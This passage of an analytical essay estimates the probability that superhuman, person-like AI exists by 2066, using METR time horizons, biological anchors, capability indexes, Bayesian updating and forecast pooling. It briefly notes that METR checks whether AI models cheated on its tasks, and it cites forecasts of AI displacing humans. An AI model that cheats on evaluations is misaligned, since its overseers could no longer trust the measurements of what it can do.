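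With updated inputs, the model gives 2030, but this is only limited reassurance. By 2025 many forecasters already expected AGI around then, so the result shows that the model agrees with current opinion, not that it can predict when AGI will actually arrive. Nobody can test the other half of the model, the training requirement, until AGI exists.

Critics had objected to the requirement from the beginning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that the amount of computation in a brain is much help in estimating how much a machine that works differently would need. He also thought that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He was right that 2050 looked too late, though no wholly new approach has replaced the methods of 2020. He argues in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that the long forecast also influenced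 which research Open Philanthropy funded.

A defender of the method replies that it is flawed but better than any other way to predict AI's arrival. He argues that when engineers have compared natural and artificial versions of other things, the gap in performance has tended to be of a similar size, though he admits that the evidence for this is slight. He thinks Cotra's forecast was too late because it didn't allow for AI speeding up research before transformative AI arrives. Alexander's explanation is more convincing, because the error in estimated algorithmic progress shows up in data from years when AI gave researchers little help.

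A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives a more specific reason to distrust the brain as a guide. An animal would have to live about twice as long to double the experience it learns from, so evolution may have favoured large brains that learn from little experience. An AI company can train a smaller model on far more data, so brain size may overstate the requirement.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model, though complicated, depended on one or two uncertain numbers. He thought the continued improvement of chips mattered most, but he also noted that little evidence supported the figure for algorithms. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn said the forecast was overconfident because it used a single value for such numbers instead of a range. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

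In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but defends the method as a way to set limits on the date, which is a sensible use for it. We can use it to show that human-level AI before 2066 doesn't require an absurd amount of computation, but not to choose between 2032 and 2042 unless we know how fast algorithms will improve much more precisely than Cotra did.

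### How METR measures a time horizon

The second method uses METR's time horizon instead of an estimate of how much computation AGI needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours, though the AI may finish it in ten minutes.

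METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI six times on each task and checks whether the AI cheated. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Such a curve can take this form:

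*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the chance is 50% for a 12-hour task, 80% for a three-hour task and about 99% for a seven-minute task. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

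A time horizon describes average performance across different tasks. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Each task must also be a single connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one.

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 it has grown faster, doubling about every four months by recent estimates. METR found that steady doubling fitted its early data much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of the growth levelling off.

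### Extending the trend to a month of work

In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was about 3.1 hours. A full-time working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 5.75 times to reach it. At four months per doubling, that takes 23 months, until around April 2028. At seven months, it takes a little over 40 months, until around September 2029. A working year of 2,000 hours needs another 3.6 doublings, which moves the dates to mid-2029 and late 2031.

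A small error in the starting horizon changes the forecast little. If the horizon in May was really four hours, the one-month horizon would arrive only six to eleven weeks sooner. But the measurements can be off by much more than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months even at the faster pace.

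The uncertainty was so large because METR had few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026 METR introduced much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the week refers to METR's usual standard of 50% success, a horizon of a working month is two doublings away and would be reached in 2027 at either pace.

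### What the horizon leaves out

An AI with an 80% horizon of a month would still fail one month-long job in five. Someone who hires a lawyer or an engineer usually expects better. The required reliability matters most when tasks are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon will be years to decades on software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, while the 90% horizon on the same jobs will be more like hours or days.

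METR also compares AI with people who are new to the job. Its testers get the same instructions as the AI and know nothing else about the project, so they work more slowly than an employee who has maintained the same program for years. A two-hour task in METR's suite is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee.

A computer can check the answers to most of the tasks, but not a manager's decision about which product to develop. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Its November update included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did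 worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These failures are a serious problem for a forecast of software that outperforms the best experts in almost every field.

Horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with weaker data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The suite includes no physical work, but the 2066 claim doesn't require any.

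The ability to complete long tasks also doesn't show that an AI has a lasting character or aims of its own. It could finish a month-long task and then forget it.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses time horizons to forecast an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

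The model combines the two methods. A forecaster first chooses the horizon length an automated coder would need. The model then uses the past relationship between horizons and effective computing to estimate how much effective computing that would take, and uses projected growth in effective computing to estimate the date. It also allows for AI speeding up research before that date.

Much still depends on judgement. One of Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project guesses that the biggest reason their dates differ is "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far recent progress in coding will go. Kokotajlo also thinks that an automated coder needn't handle the longest tasks at first, as long as its horizon grows faster than the length of the tasks it has to do.

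OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence of how far off the milestone is. It reports a survey that asked 101 of the company's research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, whereas an automated coder would be worth more than all the software engineers. The comparison is inexact, because a team includes people who do other work, and a hypothetical sacrifice for three months is easier to accept than permanent layoffs.

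Even if an automated coder arrives in mid-2028, it would not have to outperform the best experts in other fields, which the 2066 claim requires.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being useful for tracking progress once models score close to 100%, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which accounts for how hard each test is. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT.

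Among models that METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A rise of 14 points a year therefore implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and a rise of 16.4 points implies one every 3.7 months. These figures are close to the recent trend in METR's measurements, but they don't independently confirm it, because the five-point rule comes from the same horizons and both measures favour tasks with answers that are easy to check.

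METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled. The estimate rests partly on the company's own version of the index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the earlier rate may have been unusually low and that the index may overstate real gains.

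The index has no score that marks human-level AI, so it can be used to estimate how fast AI is improving but not when it will reach human level. It is most useful as a check on METR's trend. If time horizons kept doubling while the index levelled off, METR's choice of tasks would be a likely explanation.

### The gap between tests and real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their models succeed at work their staff need done. At OpenAI, agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

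The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to estimate 80% horizons for real research. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, he gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI has risen much more slowly than the trend on tests.

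OpenAI's two pairs of figures can support both optimistic and sceptical forecasts. If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 18 months. These estimates are rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the tasks in the data. But they suggest that the length of tasks agents can do some of the time is growing much faster than the length they can do reliably. On METR's own tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

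OpenAI warns that staff may also have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate the progress.

The table repeats the extrapolation to a 167-hour month from three starting points.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success: about 40 hours, September 2026 | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
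| METR's tasks, 80% success: 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Real work at OpenAI, 80% success: 16 minutes, October 2026 | 9.3 | November 2029 | March 2032 |

If the last horizon doubled only every 18 months, it would reach a month around 2040. Naam's evidence therefore counts strongly against forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028, but much less against a forecast for 2066.

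### Limits on power, chips and spending

All these dates assume that growth continues at its present pace, which it can't do for long. A company that spends $1 billion on training a model and triples the amount every year will be spending $1 trillion a little over six years later. The world's annual output is only a little more than $100 trillion. Chip factories, power stations and grid connections also take years to build, however much a company is willing to pay.

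Since 2024, companies have moved much more of their computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This may explain some of the recent speed of progress, but companies can make such a shift only once. If reinforcement learning's share of training computation rises from 1% to 50%, it grows 50-fold with no increase in the total, but after that the share can at most double. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth in the horizon will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, from about tenfold a year towards the earlier threefold. The 3.6-month doubling time from November is still equivalent to tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then.

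METR looked for bottlenecks during its 11 weeks at Anthropic and found no significant ones in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. Even if the conclusion is correct, a severe bottleneck could still occur in 2030.

To see how much a slowdown would matter, suppose effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year until mid-2030, then 1.8-fold a year as spending stops rising and better algorithms become harder to find.

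| Training requirement, with 2020 algorithms | Date if growth continues | Date if it slows in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ operations | 2032 | 2037 |
| 10³⁸ operations | 2035 | 2048 |

The slowdown adds five years in the first case and nearly 14 in the second. It would delay AI beyond 2066 only if the requirement were tens of millions of times higher than 10³⁵. A shortage of chips or power is therefore a good reason to move a forecast from the early 2030s to the 2040s, but it is not enough by itself to move the forecast past 2066.

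### Weak effects on output and jobs

If AI were close to replacing experts, we might expect to see the effect in what companies produce. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, the two figures could be compatible, because doing half the work 12 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast.

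OpenAI also still needs people. Its researchers came up with most of the key ideas behind its recent models, and it has hired more staff to work on safety. In the wider economy, AI has not caused mass unemployment or a clear jump in output.

However, economic statistics are slow to reflect new technology. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't speed up until the mid-1990s. Companies have to reorganise before a new technology saves them much work, and an AI that does 80% of a job may not replace anyone. Weak economic effects today are good evidence that AI can't yet do most jobs alone, but they don't help much in predicting when it will be able to.

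### Whether current methods are enough

A more basic objection is that more computation won't produce human-level AI without new ideas. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that language models are the wrong route. They learn mostly from text, which leaves out much of what a child learns by watching and handling things, and in his view they lack the model of the world that planning requires. He has also argued that their errors accumulate because they build an answer one piece at a time. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that can't be corrected, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 37%.

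The growth of the time horizon is the best evidence against the argument about errors. In 2020, models could handle only tasks that take a person a few seconds. Models can now often complete tasks that take a person many hours, partly because they notice their mistakes and try again. This doesn't address LeCun's point about learning from the physical world, and the failures on judgement in METR's latest tests suggest that something may still be missing. Over half the researchers in the Cybernews poll also thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

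Progress has been fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and a model can practise millions of times. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research programme was worth starting. If reinforcement learning continues to work mainly where answers can be checked quickly, AI could be far better than people at programming and still mediocre at much else. Extending the coding trend would then give a date decades too early for the 2066 claim.

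Yudkowsky's argument against Cotra also applies here. AI could come from current methods or from better ones found later, so doubts about current methods should delay a forecast by less than the doubter may think. The current approach took 14 years to get from the 2012 image-recognition contest to GPT-6 Astra. If it stalled tomorrow, nearly three more periods of that length would fit before the end of 2066, though researchers might not find a replacement.

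## Combining the estimates

If we count only the years of failed effort, human-level AI has about a 10% chance of arriving by 2066 on Davidson's central assumption and a 36% chance under Laplace's rule. Both estimates leave out what AI can do today, and a forecaster who wants to include that evidence needs a rule for how much it should change them.

### Updating the base rate

Bayes' rule works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

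*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives a simple example. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair one does half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. The odds that the coin has two heads rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3.

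For AI, the evidence is the progress made by 2026, when the best systems often complete tasks that take a person days. Suppose a forecaster thinks this much progress had a 50% chance if human-level AI will arrive by 2066, and a 5% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 10. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1:9, which become 10:9, or about 53%. The same ratio raises a base rate of 36% to about 85%.

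| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 36% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the evidence makes no difference) | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 10 | 53% | 85% |
| 30 | 77% | 94% |

The 5% is the hardest input to estimate. AI could have improved just as fast up to 2026 and then stalled for decades on work that requires judgement. A forecaster who finds that fairly plausible might use 25% instead, which cuts the ratio to 2 and the first result to 18%.

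### Counting the same evidence twice

Time horizons, benchmark scores and capability indexes measure the same few models. If a forecaster gives each a likelihood ratio of 10 and multiplies them, the product is 1,000, and a 10% base rate becomes 99%. This calculation is valid only if the three results are independent evidence.

Satopää and his colleagues use their coin to show the difference. Suppose two people each report a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. The best combined estimate is 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched separate flips. Their reports are identical in both cases, so choosing between the two estimates requires knowing whether they watched the same flip.

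Averaging a base rate with an expert forecast causes the same problem. LEAP's experts gave human-level AI about a 60% chance by 2065, and they presumably knew that nobody had built it in 70 years of trying. If we average their 60% with the 10% base rate, we get 35%, but we count the 70 years twice, once in the base rate and once in the experts' forecast. If we first raise the base rate to 53% because of recent progress, the average is about 56%. Both estimates then rely on the same progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

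It makes more sense to use the base rate to test the expert forecast. Moving from a base rate of 10% to a forecast of 60% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13.5, so we can ask whether today's evidence is that strong. If we think the experts neglected the long history of failure, we can lower their figure to correct that mistake.

### Multiplying the parts

The 2066 claim has three main parts: human-level AI arrives in time, AI goes on to outperform the best experts, and at least one such system is an autonomous, human-like person. The probability of the whole claim is

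*P*(human-level) × *P*(superhuman, given human-level) × *P*(person, given both)

The inputs below are illustrations, chosen to show how the calculation works. The last two columns show what happens when only one input changes.

| Part | Low case | High case | Low case with this part raised | High case with this part lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2066 | 35% | 85% | 13% | 25% |
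| Far greater ability by 2066, given that | 50% | 90% | 9% | 34% |
| An autonomous, human-like person by 2066, given both | 30% | 80% | 14% | 23% |
| **Whole claim** | **5%** | **61%** | | |

For human-level AI, updating a 10% base rate by a likelihood ratio of 5 gives roughly 35%, and updating 36% by a ratio of 10 gives roughly 85%. The second input, the chance of the next step by 2066, depends on how much time is left after human-level AI arrives. If that chance is 90% for an early arrival and 50% for a late one, and the two are equally likely, the right figure is the average, 70%. For the third input, 30% suits someone who expects the best AI of the 2060s to be a collection of impersonal tools, and 80% suits someone who thinks at least one of many developers will give a general model a lasting character.

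The third input affects the result most, slightly more than the first, and has the least evidence behind it. This ranking depends on the range used for each input. If the low case used the unadjusted base rate of 10% for human-level AI, that input would matter far more than the others, and the low case would be 1.5%.

Allowing 300 years removes most of the doubt about timing, but a permanent ban or a lack of interest in person-like AI could still make the claim false. Again as illustrations, inputs of 60%, 80% and 40% give 19%, while inputs of 95%, 95% and 90% give 81%.

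### Two opposite mistakes

Treating a forecast of human-level AI as a forecast of digital persons gives too high a probability. In the high case, it gives 85% instead of 61%. In the low case, it gives 35%, nearly seven times the correct figure.

The opposite mistake is to multiply the parts as if they were independent. Suppose someone separately estimates how likely AI is to far exceed the best experts by 2066. In the low case, the estimate is 0.35 × 0.5 = 17.5%, which already includes the doubt about whether AI will reach human level. Using 17.5% in the calculation instead of 50% counts that doubt twice and lowers the result from 5% to under 2%.

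Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". In August 2015, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two by Silver's numbers, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Each success was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so the later stages should have had higher probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to raise these probabilities enough when they only imagine the earlier successes. For the 2066 claim, the third input should be estimated for a world that already has superhuman AI. No government in that world has managed to stop AI development, so a successful ban on human-like AI is less likely than it seems today.

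Yudkowsky also warns that people favour middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. If we split the third part into autonomy, memory, character and lasting aims and give each 50%, the third input drops to 6% and the low case to about 1%. But software that pursues aims for months almost certainly has some lasting memory, so the four probabilities can't all be 50% if we estimate each one assuming the other traits.

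Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving frozen people as an especially bad example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he wanted to see how well the method works in practice before anyone called it a fallacy. One reader who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. The method seems reasonable here, because the claim has only three parts and requires all of them.

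### Pooling several forecasters

Each input can come from a group of forecasters, and the method of pooling their forecasts can matter. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. For two forecasts, this is the square root of the product of their odds, so 1:99 and 1:9 give about 1:30, or 3.2%.

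The geometric mean responds more to extreme forecasts, which helps if the person who gives 1% knows something the other doesn't, but can also be dangerous. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one in a trillion, the geometric mean is about one in a million, even though the first engineer's forecast is reason enough not to cross. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that neither method has all the properties theorists have listed for a good pooling method.

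On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the choice of method made less difference than whether newer forecasts counted for more:

| Brier score (lower is better) | All forecasts equal | Newer forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Plain average | 0.138 | 0.122 |

Metaculus's own formula, which also accounts for forecasters' past accuracy, scored 0.110 on a slightly smaller set, but it has done less well since. Track records therefore seem worth using.

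The median's gain of one standard deviation in the XPT suggests that pooling forecasts improves accuracy more reliably than using any particular formula. But Prieto found no further improvement as the number of forecasters per question rose from 25 to 100.

A group's average also tends to be too close to 50%, even if every member is well calibrated, because each member has only some of the group's information. Forecasters sometimes correct for this by "extremizing", or moving the average towards 0% or 100%. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 60% into 69%. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), an average needs little extremizing if it comes from a team that works closely together, and a lot if the forecasts come from very different sources. AI experts read the same papers and use the same models, so extremizing LEAP's 60% by much would be a mistake.

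The combined range for a group of experts should reflect their disagreement as well as each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half the variation in its experts' forecasts. If variation here means variance, the combined range should be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own.

The low and high cases for 2066 are two sets of assumptions, and at most one can be right, so an arithmetic mean suits them better than a geometric mean. If they are equally likely, the arithmetic mean is 33% and the geometric mean is 23%. If the high case has only a 25% chance of being the right one, the weighted arithmetic mean is 19%.

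### When experts and superforecasters disagree

Changing a question's wording may shift forecasts by more than two groups appear to disagree. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares several questions put to participants in the same tournament. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 42% by 2070. But a survey after the tournament defined AGI as requiring either cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation, and superforecasters gave that only a 13% chance by 2070.

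Experts answered 25% to that last question. Averaging the two groups equally gives 19%, and giving the experts double weight gives 21%. Changing the weights moves the combined estimate by two points, while changing the question moved the superforecasters' answer by almost 30 points. The stricter definition explains some of that difference, but Hadshar also found inconsistent answers. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, yet 38% agreed that it would arise by 2072.

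The two groups now differ little on when human-level AI will arrive, with conditional medians only three years apart in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. They may still disagree about what follows. In 2023, the institute's project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

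Eight weeks of reading and discussion barely changed the minds of either the sceptics or the worried group about the risk of catastrophe. They also looked for questions that would settle their dispute by 2030, but one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. A forecaster can't count on the next few years to show who is right, so it is better to calculate the result under each view. Suppose there is a 60% chance of human-level AI and a 50% chance of meeting the personhood condition. If the chance of far greater ability by 2066 is 20% on the sceptics' view and 90% on the worried group's, the chance of the whole claim is 6% or 27%. Publishing both figures is more informative than publishing their average, 16.5%.

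Track records give a slight reason to favour experts on AI over superforecasters, since the experts underestimated its recent progress by less. But the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the much nearer future. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 finding that superforecasters predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predict events 60 days ahead, but 300 days is only about 2% of forty years.

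AI forecasters can't yet settle the matter either. They now match top human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they too have underestimated AI progress. Some specialists regard these repeated underestimates as one large correlated error, which might not continue. Tests about a year earlier also found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind that the second and third inputs require.

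### A checklist for a new forecast

- **Event:** What exactly has to exist, by what date, and who decides whether it does?
- **Number:** Is it a probability, a median date or a share of the people asked, and does it depend on a condition such as "if it happens this century"?
- **People:** Who answered, how did the organisers choose them, and when did they answer?
- **Missing parts:** Does the forecast cover superhuman ability and a human-like character, or only human-level AI?
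- **Multiplication:** Does each probability assume that the earlier parts have already come true?
- **Strength of evidence:** How large a likelihood ratio would it take to get from a reasonable base rate to this forecast? Going from 10% to 95% takes a ratio of 171.
- **Double counting:** Do several of the arguments rest on the same models, trends or experts?
- **Track record:** How have these forecasters done on similar questions, and how far ahead were they looking?
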